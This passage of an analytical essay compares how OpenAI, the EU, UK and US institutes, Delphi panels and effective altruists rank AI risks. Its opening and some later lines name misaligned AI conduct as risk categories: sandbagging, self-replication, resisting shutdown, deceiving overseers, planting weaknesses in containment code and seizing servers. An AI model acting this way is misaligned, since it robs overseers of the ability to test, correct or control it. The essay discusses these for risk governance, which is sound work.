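- **Autonomous replication and adaptation:** surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and gathering resources.
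- **Undermining safeguards:** deceiving overseers, for instance, or planting weaknesses in the code that is supposed to contain the model.

OpenAI promises to work out how each of these could lead to severe harm, develop better tests, and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. This is the right response when a risk fails the selection criteria only because the tests are poor. Sandbagging needs this work most, because a model that hides its abilities would make the tests for every other category less reliable.

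The answer is only partial because the research categories have no High or Critical thresholds, so no test result automatically stops a release. For most of them, OpenAI lists a "potential response" instead. For example, OpenAI might require a report on its safeguards against misalignment if a model can act alone for long periods and is also at the High threshold in any tracked category. But according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an online forum, cybersecurity is the only category that triggers a firm requirement for safeguards against misalignment.

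OpenAI tracks self-improvement, which is one route to loss of control. One of its concerns about the Critical threshold for self-improvement is that AI research could speed up so much that people lose control of the system.

Alignment research also gets support as a safeguard. To show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, OpenAI's staff can argue that the model can't act alone, that it applies human values in new situations, that it reliably follows instructions, that oversight would catch it, or that it has no access to anything dangerous. The arguments about values and instructions depend on progress in alignment, so even a company that worries only about cyberattacks has a reason to fund alignment research. In August 2026, OpenAI began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

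Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, which OpenAI says partly informed its own criteria, had four very similar tests. A risk had to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI added that it must be measurable. Loss of control would have had a good chance of passing Meta's four tests, but Meta's list covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. A risk that meets the criteria can still be left off the list if nobody proposes a scenario for it.

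### Which risks the EU made mandatory

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply.

Under the Code, a systemic risk must meet all three essential conditions taken from the Act. It must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale from the developer through other businesses to their users. The Code also lists characteristics that are not required but strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic, such as wide reach, speed, a tendency to set off further harms, and difficulty of reversal. These are more like criteria in a score, but the Code gives them no weights.

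Every signatory to the Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The Code's examples include threats to privacy, non-discrimination, the environment and democratic processes. But each developer judges whether these other risks are systemic for its own model, so in practice it has far more freedom to set them aside than the four required risks.

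The EU thus requires companies to cover loss of control, although it is hard to measure, and manipulation, although OpenAI had just dropped persuasion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the Code and with a Californian law on frontier AI, covers all four risks. It describes three tiers of capability for loss of control, but calls them exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. It has no tiers for manipulation, and OpenAI repeats its view that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. In announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

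A regulator can therefore make a company write about a risk that the company's own criteria exclude, but this doesn't guarantee good tests for that risk. The mandatory list is still useful because it requires OpenAI to keep working on a method and lets outsiders see how little of one it has so far.

The same document has a much lower threshold for severity. It counts a risk if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The financial figure is hundreds of times lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework, but the single-incident requirement partly offsets the difference. A cyberattack that costs $1 billion meets this threshold, but a million separate frauds that cost $1,000 each probably don't, because they probably don't count as one incident.

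The dispute over the Code was mainly about discrimination. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had moved it to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested to the European Commission that this made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, which they called dangerous and undemocratic. The final version added a requirement to search for other risks but did not include discrimination among the four mandatory ones.

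The best argument for leaving discrimination out is that it is not specific to the most advanced models. Simple software can also reject job applicants unfairly, and the Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. A model's developer may also know very little about how an employer uses it. But a bias in the model itself passes to every business that builds on it, which fits the Code's condition about spreading at scale very well. Each business can test only its own product, and only the developer can correct the bias at its source. A mandatory assessment of the model would therefore have added something that the rules on hiring don't provide.

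The Commission's research list was slightly wider than the mandatory list, since the AI Office's 2025 tender also included a contract lot for sociotechnical risks.

### Two institutes that dropped "safety" from their names

The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also created a team for criminal misuse together with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, presented the change as a way to protect citizens and national security while the country used AI for economic growth. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, criticised the government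 for explicitly excluding bias.

The new remit covers both alignment and some near-term harms, including fraud and child abuse, so it doesn't follow the usual division between the two. The institute's Alignment Project shows that it still works on alignment. It also still researches persuasion, since the study by Hackenburg and colleagues has eight authors, five of whom work at least partly at the institute. The remit leaves out bias because the government didn't regard it as a security problem. In effect, a risk has to be relevant to security to be included, so the remit would exclude even a bias that put thousands of people out of work.

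Specialising in security makes some sense for a government body. It can work with intelligence agencies and weapons experts, who have knowledge about nuclear risks that OpenAI lacks, while universities can study bias without a security clearance. But universities usually lack the institute's access to models before release. If the institute doesn't look for bias then, outsiders may have to wait until the public is already using the model.

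The United States followed in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as those from cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also told the centre to check foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and hostile influence, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, two tasks that the UK government had not stressed.

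The American institute had already begun to move away from fairness. In March 2025, researchers who worked with it received new terms that removed AI safety and fairness from their goals and included a request to reduce "ideological bias". One of them warned anonymously that algorithms might then discriminate by income or other characteristics without anyone checking. The government was still concerned with bias, but its focus had shifted from discrimination between groups of people to political slant.

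The department did not include loss of control among its examples. A centre that concentrates on demonstrable risks could still study it, for example by showing that a model resists shutdown in a test. But concentrating on demonstrable risks favours those with good existing tests, as does OpenAI's requirement that risks be measurable. The department did not announce a second list for severe risks that nobody can demonstrate yet.

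## How much does alignment's rank change when the weights change?

OpenAI's gates and the EU's mandatory list either include a risk or exclude it. When a panel adds up weighted scores instead, anyone can change the weights and recalculate the ranking. *Delphi Study Report* (Santiago, Stahl and colleagues, 2020) provides enough scores for readers to try this with AI. The report was part of SHERPA, the EU project whose guidelines TechEthos cited when it left AI out.

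### Three criteria, three winners

The SHERPA team invited 231 experts, and about 100 agreed to take part. The first round began in late 2019 with open questions, including which three ethical or human rights issues raised by AI and big data mattered most. It produced 41 usable responses. Lack of transparency came up 19 times, and privacy and bias 17 times each. The "awakening" of AI, the team's label for the issue closest to alignment, came up twice.

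The team turned the answers into a list of 39 issues, adding some from its own case studies, interviews and online survey. Between March and June 2020, 26 people scored these issues from 1 to 5 on three criteria: reach (how many people the issue affects), significance (its impact on individuals, which is close to severity) and attention (how likely it is to lead to public debate). Santiago and colleagues then averaged the three scores, so each criterion had a third of the weight.

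| Issue | Reach | Significance | Attention | Average | Place out of 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of personal data | 4.27 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 4.05 | 1st |
| Lack of privacy | 4.19 | 3.85 | 3.85 | 3.96 | 2nd |
| Bias and discrimination | 3.60 | 4.40 | 3.40 | 3.80 | 4th |
| Disappearance of jobs | 3.29 | 3.71 | 4.00 | 3.67 | Joint 11th |
| Harm to physical integrity | 3.17 | 3.67 | 3.58 | 3.47 | 21st |
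| "Awakening" of AI | 2.78 | 2.74 | 3.52 | 3.01 | 35th |

Misuse of data ranks first on reach, bias ranks first on significance, and job loss ranks first on attention. The "awakening" of AI ranks last on reach and significance but fourth on attention.

The third round, in September and October 2020, brought 43 usable responses but was about solutions rather than issues. Each person could pick up to three measures for immediate action from the 15 that had scored best in the second round. The issue scores therefore come from a single round, and nobody revised them after seeing what the others thought, although such revision is normally the point of a Delphi study.

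The solutions ranked differently in the second and third rounds. Investigative journalism had the highest average score in the second round, 4.48, but got only five of the 117 votes in the third. Methods for testing AI systems had scored 3.90 and got the most votes, 16. The difference may come partly from a change in who replied and partly from the change in task, since respondents scored every option in the second round but chose three in the third. Better testing would help with alignment as well as bias, so a problem near the bottom of the list of issues could still benefit from the top-ranked solutions.

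SHERPA also departed from its own panel. No regulatory measure reached the panel's top 15, but the project recommended stronger EU rules and an EU agency for AI based on its other research.

### Changing the weights

Suppose a funder gives public debate more weight than it has in SHERPA's average, and splits the rest equally between reach and significance. The next table shows the resulting ranks of four issues, recalculated from the published scores.

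| Weight on attention | Privacy | Bias | Job loss | "Awakening" of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Joint 6th | 8th | 29th | 39th |
| One third (SHERPA's average) | 2nd | 4th | Joint 11th | 35th |
| Half | 1st | 5th | 3rd | 30th |
| Three quarters | 1st | 5th | 2nd | 14th |
| All | 2nd | Joint 6th | 1st | 4th |

Job loss changes rank much more than privacy does when the weights change. A board that wanted a safe choice would pick privacy or misuse of data, because both rank high however much weight its members give to public debate.

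The break-even weight is the weight at which two issues tie. Job loss scores 0.60 higher than bias on attention, while bias scores an average of 0.50 higher on the other two criteria. If attention carries a share *w* of the weight, they tie when 0.60*w* = 0.50(1 − *w*), so *w* is about 45 per cent. A board whose members want to give attention between 20 and 40 per cent doesn't need to agree on an exact figure to rank these two issues, because bias ranks higher throughout that range.

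"Awakening" would overtake bias only if attention received about 91 per cent of the weight. Few people would defend that weighting for a study of ethics and human rights.

Privacy, job loss and physical harm all score higher than "awakening" on all three criteria, so they dominate it. One option dominates another when it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one, and no positive weights can then reverse their order. "Awakening" therefore can't rise above fourth. Even to reach fourth, it would need almost 99 per cent of the weight to be on attention, because it leads misuse of data by only 0.02 on that criterion and is far behind on the other two.

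Dominance holds only for the criteria that a panel has scored. Suppose a funder adds irreversibility as a fourth criterion with equal weight, and gives "awakening" a 5 and job loss a 2 (invented scores). "Awakening" then averages 3.51 and job loss 3.25. Changing the original weights could not have put "awakening" ahead. People who think SHERPA's panel underrated the danger from advanced AI should therefore argue more about its choice of criteria and less about the weights.

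### How much of the order is noise?

Many neighbouring issues on the list are too close to rank exactly. *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Brooks and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the same study, reports that the confidence intervals are between 0.14 and 0.2 and that many of the differences between items are below 0.15.

Even those intervals look too narrow. If 25 raters' scores had a standard deviation of one point, which would be ordinary on a five-point scale, the margin of error on their average would be about ±0.4. A margin of ±0.2 would require a standard deviation of about half a point.

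The questionnaire listed "power relations" and "power asymmetries" as separate issues but described them in exactly the same words, which provides an accidental check on its reliability. The panel gave the first an average of 3.53 and the second 3.67, which put them in 16th and joint 11th place. Their attention scores differed by 0.24. Some raters may have seen a difference between the two labels, but this result is a good reason not to read much into five-place gaps elsewhere in the ranking.

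On these scores, "awakening" can't rise above fourth, but its true ceiling might be third because physical harm beats it on attention by only 0.06. Its last place on reach is also uncertain, since it depends on a gap of 0.01. So is the break-even weight for job loss and bias, which is 45 per cent but could be anywhere from 38 to 56 per cent if the attention score for job loss is wrong by 0.2. But "awakening" scores more than 1.6 points below bias on significance, and no plausible margin of error would remove that gap.

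That low score is harder to interpret because the two publications define significance differently. The 2020 report defines it as the impact on individuals, and the panel answered that question. The main text of the 2023 paper calls it "overall societal importance", although the appendix reprints the original question. The two definitions could easily produce different rankings, since damage to a democracy may be very important to society while changing few people's daily lives. The 2.74 for "awakening" is therefore a judgement about its impact on individuals, not its importance to society.

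The label is a further problem because its description on the questionnaire covered the singularity (a point at which AI improves itself faster and faster), machine consciousness, superintelligence and the future relationship between humanity and technology. An expert who thought conscious machines were science fiction but worried about a system that resists being shut down could give only one score for both. Part of alignment may also have been counted under "unintended, unforeseeable adverse impacts", which ranked joint 28th.

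There was no separate criterion for probability either. A superintelligent system that killed everyone would affect as many people as possible as badly as possible, so a rater who considered only the harm would have to give 5 for both reach and significance. Scores below 3 suggest that most of the panel marked the issue down because they thought it unlikely, or weren't thinking about extinction. They also scored it more than two years before ChatGPT was released. The 35th place is quite good evidence of how a list of criteria and labels can produce a low rank, but weak evidence about alignment.

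### Does public debate count for or against a problem?

SHERPA's average counts attention in an issue's favour. ETICA did much the same when it ranked technologies partly by how likely they were to cause ethical debate. Effective altruists who score neglectedness instead count the attention a problem already gets against working on it.

Reversing the sign of one criterion can shift the rankings more than any reasonable change in its weight. Subtracting each attention score from 6, for example, turns a 5 into a 1. With all three criteria still weighted equally, privacy then falls from 2nd place to 31st, bias from 4th to 19th, and job loss from joint 11th to 38th. The accuracy of data, which the panel thought significant but unlikely to cause much public debate, rises from 17th to 1st.

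"Awakening" drops to last place because it scored well only on attention. This might surprise effective altruists, who usually find that neglectedness raises alignment's rank. They measure neglectedness by money and staff, while SHERPA asked about public debate. Superintelligence can get plenty of coverage in films and newspapers while hardly anyone works on controlling it.

A funder could therefore replace the reversed attention score for "awakening", 2.48, with a 5 for neglected research. If the other issues kept their reversed scores, this one change would move "awakening" up a long way, to joint 23rd. It would still be in the lower half of the list because the panel scored its reach and significance so low.

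Stahl and colleagues count attention both positively and negatively within one paper. They compare the three scores in a diagram and conclude that most issues get less attention than they deserve. They name job loss and "awakening" as exceptions that may get more than the experts' level of concern would justify. This reading is sensible, but it treats a high attention score as a sign of excess, whereas a high attention score raises the average from the 2020 report.

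Public controversy can reasonably count for or against a topic. A parliament's advisers need to have something ready when a controversy starts, and public disagreement may reveal values that the experts left out, as it did in the debate over EPA's priorities. A charity with $1 million to spend on research has less reason to choose a subject that is already widely covered in the news, since other funders have probably noticed it too. One score used for both purposes will serve neither, so a panel would do better to ask separately how much the public cares and how many people are already working on the problem.

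### Ten thousand certain deaths or a 1 per cent chance of eight billion

Even with sensible criteria, a panel can lose most of the information about severity when it converts harms into points. Suppose one harm is certain to kill 10,000 people, and another has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion. The second causes 80 million deaths on average, 8,000 times as many as the first.

Suppose a panel rates both harms on five-point scales. It gives the first 3 for severity and 5 for probability, and the second 5 for severity and 1 for probability.

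| | 10,000 certain deaths | 1% chance of 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 10,000 | 80 million |
| Severity score | 3 | 5 |
| Probability score | 5 | 1 |
| Sum | 8 | 6 |
| Product | 15 | 5 |

The first, smaller harm ranks higher by both methods. The second harm is 800,000 times deadlier if it happens but scores only two points higher on severity, while the first is only 100 times more likely but scores four points higher on probability. The second harm would rank higher in the sum only if the panel gave severity more than two thirds of the weight.

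The two harms would rank in the right order if each extra point meant the same multiple on both scales. With one point for every factor of ten, 10,000 deaths score 4 and certainty scores 0, for a total of 4. Eight billion deaths score about 9.9 and a 1 per cent chance scores −2, for a total of 7.9. The gap of 3.9 points corresponds to the factor of 8,000 between their expected deaths. This is why 80,000 Hours uses logarithmic scores, though the total is only as reliable as the 1 per cent estimate.

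Safety engineers know a version of this problem from the risk matrix, a grid that gives a priority rating to each combination of probability and severity. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that such a grid can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

Even a risk matrix with only four squares can give a higher priority to the risk with the smaller expected loss. Suppose a company calls a probability high if it is above 50 per cent and a loss high if it is above $50 million. A risk with both counts as high priority, one with either as medium, and one with neither as low. A 40 per cent chance of losing $40 million gets a low rating, although the expected loss is $16 million. A 10 per cent chance of losing $60 million gets a medium rating, although the expected loss is only $6 million.

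Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when severe risks tend to be improbable and probable risks tend to be mild. AI risks roughly fit this pattern. Fraud and biased decisions happen daily and mostly do limited damage each time, while the worst outcomes are much less likely. Cox also objected to using the ratings to divide a budget, since they leave out how much risk a measure would remove and what it would cost.

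Coarse scales avoid false precision. Nobody can say whether the chance of losing control of AI is 1 per cent or 3 per cent, and a score of "2 out of 5" doesn't require a panel to decide. But broad bands, each ten times higher than the last, also allow for this uncertainty, and they don't put a few thousand deaths and human extinction in adjacent categories.

### What happens to extinction in an average

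Saeri and colleagues avoided part of the problem by asking their experts for the probability of each of five levels of harm. In terms of deaths, MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, from the same project, defines level 3 as 1 to 99, level 4 as up to a million, and level 5 as more than a million or a threat to humanity's existence. The top level therefore includes both a disaster that kills two million people and one that kills eight billion.

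The averages compress the differences further. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the calculation with a risk that has a 20 per cent chance of negligible harm, 30 per cent of minor, 30 per cent of substantial, 15 per cent of severe and 5 per cent of catastrophic, which gives an expected severity of 2.55. Halving the chance of catastrophe, so that those outcomes became merely severe, might save millions of lives, but it would lower the score only to 2.525, a difference small enough to be lost in rounding.

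On this scale, 10,000 certain deaths would score 4.00. A 1 per cent chance of extinction with negligible harm otherwise would score 1.04, less than the 2.00 for a certainty of moderate injuries and no deaths. The average gives equal weight to the steps from level 1 to level 2 and from level 4 to level 5, even though the lower step may add no deaths and the higher one may multiply them by a thousand.

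The same web page also gives the combined chance of substantial, severe or catastrophic harm, which is 50 per cent in the example. This measure is useful for judging whether serious harm is likely, but it can't distinguish one death from extinction, because a single death is enough to count as substantial.

In the experts' published answers, misalignment did not make the top five for expected severity, but false information did. Yet if governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at about 17 per cent for misalignment and 12.8 per cent for false information. A funder who wants to prevent catastrophes would therefore put misalignment first, while one who goes by expected severity would choose false information. The interval around the 12.8 per cent figure reaches 18.1 per cent, so neither funder should be very confident about the order.

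One of the study's rules probably favoured risks with many kinds of effect. MIT FutureTech notes that if a risk could cause several types of harm, experts were to use the highest level that applied. The ten types include deaths, financial losses, privacy and democratic norms, so a risk could count as catastrophic without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions may not match across types. For example, they say permanent authoritarian rule might belong beside 100 million deaths rather than one million.

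### From 35th place to joint first?

Comparing the two Delphi studies can't show whether experts came to take alignment much more seriously between 2020 and 2025, because almost everything else changed too.

The later study spreads what SHERPA grouped under "awakening" across at least three of its 24 risks: AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones (misalignment), AI with dangerous capabilities, and the welfare of AI systems. Dangerous capabilities, which the study defines to include mass harm from misaligned systems, tied for first place on expected severity, while misalignment itself was outside the top five. Someone could therefore quote the study accurately to support or to dispute the claim that experts rank alignment at the top.

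The panels also differed. SHERPA drew on its own stakeholder board and its contacts in AI ethics and human rights, most of them European. Saeri and colleagues recruited people who work on harms from AI more generally, of whom 46 per cent claimed expertise in misalignment and 37 per cent in unfair discrimination. The technology had also changed, from a research subject to something hundreds of millions of people used every week.

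When all 272 experts could name three top concerns from the full list, 26.8 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5 per cent the centralisation of power, and 22.1 per cent disinformation and influence. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality each got 21.6 per cent. Even the leading risk was missing from nearly three quarters of the experts' lists, so the panel gives funders no consensus on the top concerns.

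A panel of forecasters would probably have given lower numbers. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments in which the estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. One tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths instead of one million, which explains some of the difference. But earlier research has also found that specialists give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. There is no agreed way to weigh the specialists' greater knowledge of the subject against the forecasters' better calibration for unprecedented events.

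The problem of signs also arises in this study. If governments and companies take pragmatic measures, the experts' estimate for misalignment falls by 8 points to 9 per cent, below environmental harm (12 per cent) and the centralisation of power (11 per cent). A funder who expects these measures to happen anyway would rank misalignment lower, since less risk remains, but one who could help bring them about might rank it higher, because they seem to cut the risk almost in half. The estimate for the centralisation of power falls by only about two fifths, from 18 to 11 per cent.

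Saeri and colleagues warn against reading too much into these reductions. A large fall may mean that experts consider a risk tractable, that work on it is already under way, or that the risk started high and had further to fall. The researchers did not ask about tractability, and they left "pragmatic" vague enough that experts could have had different policies in mind. The second funder's reasoning is sound, but it needs a survey on what a particular measure would achieve.

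### Which way each scheme pushes alignment

The next table compares the schemes. The directions are judgements about how alignment would fare under each criterion, and in several cases nobody using the scheme ever scored alignment.

| Scheme | What tends to raise alignment | What tends to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1979 | Foresight | Dependence on interest in Congress |
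| EPA's comparison, 1987 | Irreversibility, in the ecologists' ranking | Need for some estimate of existing harm |
| ELSI programme | Nothing, since Congress fixed the subject and the share | Nothing, for the same reason |
| ETICA | Likely ethical debate | Doubt that the technology would arrive |
| TechEthos | Need for new guidance, if scored apart from the rest of AI | Existing guidance on AI; preference for shorter-term impacts |
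| SHERPA (Santiago and colleagues) | Attention | Reach and significance, as the panel scored them |
| Effective altruism | Importance; neglectedness | Tractability, on sceptical estimates |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Severity; novelty; irreversibility | Measurability |
| EU Code of Practice | Link to the most advanced models; place on the mandatory list | Little, once on the list |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Relevance to security | Need for a "demonstrable" risk |
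| Saeri and colleagues | Chance of catastrophe | Five-year horizon; averaging of severity levels |

Alignment ranks highest when severity is a separate criterion with no upper limit. In the effective altruists' formula, a harm that is a thousand times larger counts a thousand times more. OpenAI's severity test has no upper limit either, although harms far above its threshold count no more than harms just above it. ETICA and TechEthos had no separate criterion for severity, and the two Delphi studies on AI used a scale that stopped at 5.

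Most entries in the right-hand column concern whether the technology will arrive, whether harm will come within five years, or whether anyone can measure or demonstrate that harm. These could change even if the weights stayed the same. If a developer showed convincingly that one of its models had tried to escape human control, alignment would do better under OpenAI's measurability gate and the American centre's demand for demonstrable risks. It would also attract more money and researchers and so lose some of its advantage on neglectedness.

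## Should nearer harms come first?

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues excludes harms that occur after 2030, and TechEthos preferred technologies whose effects would come soon. Both teams did this because they wanted better evidence. Some critics of AI companies go further and think researchers should prioritize the harms people already suffer over any that might happen later.

### The case for present harms

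In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI models. According to *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, thousands of people signed it, and one of its stated aims was to avoid losing control of civilisation. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, but four of the paper's authors objected. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), calls the harms from AI "real and present" and blames the people and companies that deploy automated systems. They wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative working practices. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed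 these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

One of the four, Emily Bender, wrote with Alex Hanna in Scientific American about the harms they had in mind, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft through software that manages workers, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care.

The moral argument for starting with nearer harms is that their victims need help now. Someone in jail because a face recognition system picked the wrong person can't wait for researchers to finish with a problem that may arise in 2040. This is a good reason to act quickly, but a weaker reason to rank later harms lower. Most of the people a disaster in 2040 would kill are already alive, so even a funder who cares only about people living today would have to count them.

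Present harms are also easier to study. Researchers can count wrongful arrests, interview the people involved, persuade a police force to change its procedure, and count again. If the new procedure doesn't work, they find out within a year or two. Someone designing safeguards for a system nobody has built gets no such feedback and may spend years on the wrong design. But imminence is only a rough guide to how good the evidence will be. Alignment researchers, for example, can already study current models that recognise when they are being tested.

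Distant harms may also never happen, which is a reason to give them a lower probability. If a panel lowers its rating of loss of control because it is unlikely, and then lowers it again because it is distant and distant harms are less likely to happen, the panel has counted the same doubt twice.

Not everyone who stresses present harms dismisses later ones. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports that Timnit Gebru, another "Stochastic Parrots" author, signed a further statement on AI harms. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser who shared the statement, cited a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future ones both need urgent attention.

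### Ethical concern as a scarce resource

The argument against studying distant harms predates the dispute over the pause letter. Nordmann (2007), a philosopher of science, made it in *If and Then* about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Nanotechnology's most dramatic promises remain unfulfilled, but philosophers were then debating whether it might make people immortal or connect their minds to machines. Nordmann thought they were wasting ethical concern, which he called a scarce resource.

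The title describes an argument that starts with "if" and a technology that might become possible, then moves to a consequence that needs attention now. By the end, the technology is no longer treated as merely possible. For example, if scientists could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. That question is reasonable, but Nordmann objects to deriving from it a duty to support research on immortality today, however remote its chances.

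Forecasts can also hide the "if". Researchers had helped paralysed patients spell words on a computer by concentrating. The patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, a similar rate of progress might bring them close to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann saw in this an unstated appeal to Moore's Law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips.

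The forecast depends heavily on what "similar" means. If patients had kept gaining 9.5 bits a minute each year, they would have reached 173 bits a minute by 2020, or about 22 letters, far slower than speech. If their speed had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, they would have reached 1.4 million bits a minute.

Nordmann argued that ethicists were paying too little attention to existing technologies that seemed less exciting than mind reading. Deep brain stimulation could change a patient's movements and mood at the flick of a switch, and engineers were filling buildings with radio tags and sensors that might shape how people behave.

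Nordmann used human-level AI as one of his examples of an incredible future. Bostrom had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could be false, so it is important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann replied that being unable to rule something out isn't a good enough reason to take it seriously. He contrasted this with global warming, where people became convinced that the trend was real before they looked for ways to slow it.

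Nordmann was right that uncertainty alone can't set priorities, because there are endless things nobody can rule out. But he also suggested that we can recognise reasonable extrapolations by checking whether they underlie research that is already being funded. Human-level AI now passes that test easily, since several of the world's richest companies are trying to build it. He would probably still want ethicists to question why the companies want it before planning for its arrival.

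Critics replied that if ethicists avoided speculation, scientists would have no ethical guidance while still choosing what to develop. They added that a severe enough outcome can justify preparation even if it is very unlikely. On this view, ethicists should work wherever they can do the most good, whether or not the problem is speculative. This is the better general rule, although it doesn't protect a funder against someone who invents a very bad outcome.

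Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, takes a position between the two. He accepts that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he would call it exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics. This suggests that funders should keep a modest budget for exploring possible problems, separate from the budget for solving known ones. *The relationship between speculation and translation in bioethics* argues that exploration can be a first step towards practical work, and some alignment research has developed this way. Philosophers were discussing machines that resist being switched off long before companies had models to test for it.

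Nordmann's argument also assumes that the time people spend on distant harms would otherwise go to present ones. Whether that is true depends on how researchers behave.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma that makes any rule about timing hard to follow. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

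Brey (2012) explains that during basic research, people may not yet know what devices or applications could follow, so thinking about their consequences can be wholly speculative. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Speculating about technology in ethics* likewise says that ethicists are most useful in advance but can know only so much about a technology that barely exists.

Waiting for evidence is often the right choice when people can correct the harm, as a bank can with a wrongly refused loan. But if an AI system took control of its own servers and nobody could take them back, the evidence of the risk would be strong but too late to use. This is the main argument against putting nearer harms first, and it applies only to harms that are hard to reverse.

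### Working out the latest useful start

Research also takes time, so a funder needs to know when to start as well as when the harm will arrive. The latest useful start date is the harm's expected arrival date minus the lead time, which is how long it takes to find a remedy and get people to use it. The figures below are invented.

| | A new type of payment fraud | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|
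| Expected arrival | 2030 | 2040 |
| Lead time | 1 year | 13 years |
| Latest useful start | 2029 | 2027 |

A funder who goes by imminence would put fraud first. But work on loss of control has to start two years before work on fraud, even though the harm arrives ten years later than the harm from fraud. The lead time is long because people have to train as researchers, try several approaches that fail, and then persuade companies to adopt one that works.

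Nobody knows when loss of control would occur. Suppose 2034, 2040 and 2046 are equally likely. If the research takes 13 years, it must start by 2021, 2027 or 2033 respectively to be ready in time. A funder who starts in 2027 will be in time in two of the three cases, while one who waits until 2030 for better forecasts will be in time in only one. A mistake about the lead time matters just as much. If the research takes five years instead of 13, a funder who expects loss of control in 2040 can wait until 2035.

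The latest start shows when the choice becomes urgent, not which problem matters more. It is less useful for harms that have already arrived, because their latest start has passed. For these, it is more useful to ask how much harm another year's delay would cause.

Suppose biased medical software causes patients to lose 10,000 years of healthy life each year, and a research project would end this. Delaying the project by a year would mean losing another 10,000 healthy years. Now suppose a second project aims to prevent a catastrophe that has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would result in the loss of 100 million healthy years. If delaying this project by a year lowers the chance of preventing the catastrophe by one percentage point, the expected loss is also 10,000 healthy years (100 million × 0.01 × 0.01), so the two projects are equally urgent.

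If there is plenty of time before the catastrophe, delaying research on it by a year will make much less difference, and the medical software should come first. The delay may matter more if that research is already late. A late start can still be worthwhile, since a partial solution may reduce the damage.

### Which work can wait?

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord looked at how the value of work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) changes with its timing. One reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that people know less about what to do early on than they will later. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe may discover that another risk was more serious, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

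Some other work is worth more if people do it early. Ord lists changing course, acquiring skills or influence that last, and bringing in more people and money. An hour spent recruiting supporters might eventually produce a hundred hours of work. He also mentions research that has to go through a long series of stages, each of which depends on the one before, but he is unsure how many years ahead such research needs to begin.

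Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended mostly growth and direction work for about a decade. These factors of ten are guesses, and the advice also relied on forecasts that have since changed. In the survey he used, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among leading AI researchers was 2050. A funder who now expects it by 2032 has much less time for growth to produce results and better information about which research to do, so the advice to put off specific research is much weaker.

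After writing the essay, Ord added another reason for early research, which his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt had pointed out. If AI arrives early, few people will have had time to work on its dangers, so each extra researcher makes a bigger difference than if it arrives late, when many will have worked on them. People working today can help in either case, whereas those who start later can help only if AI arrives late.

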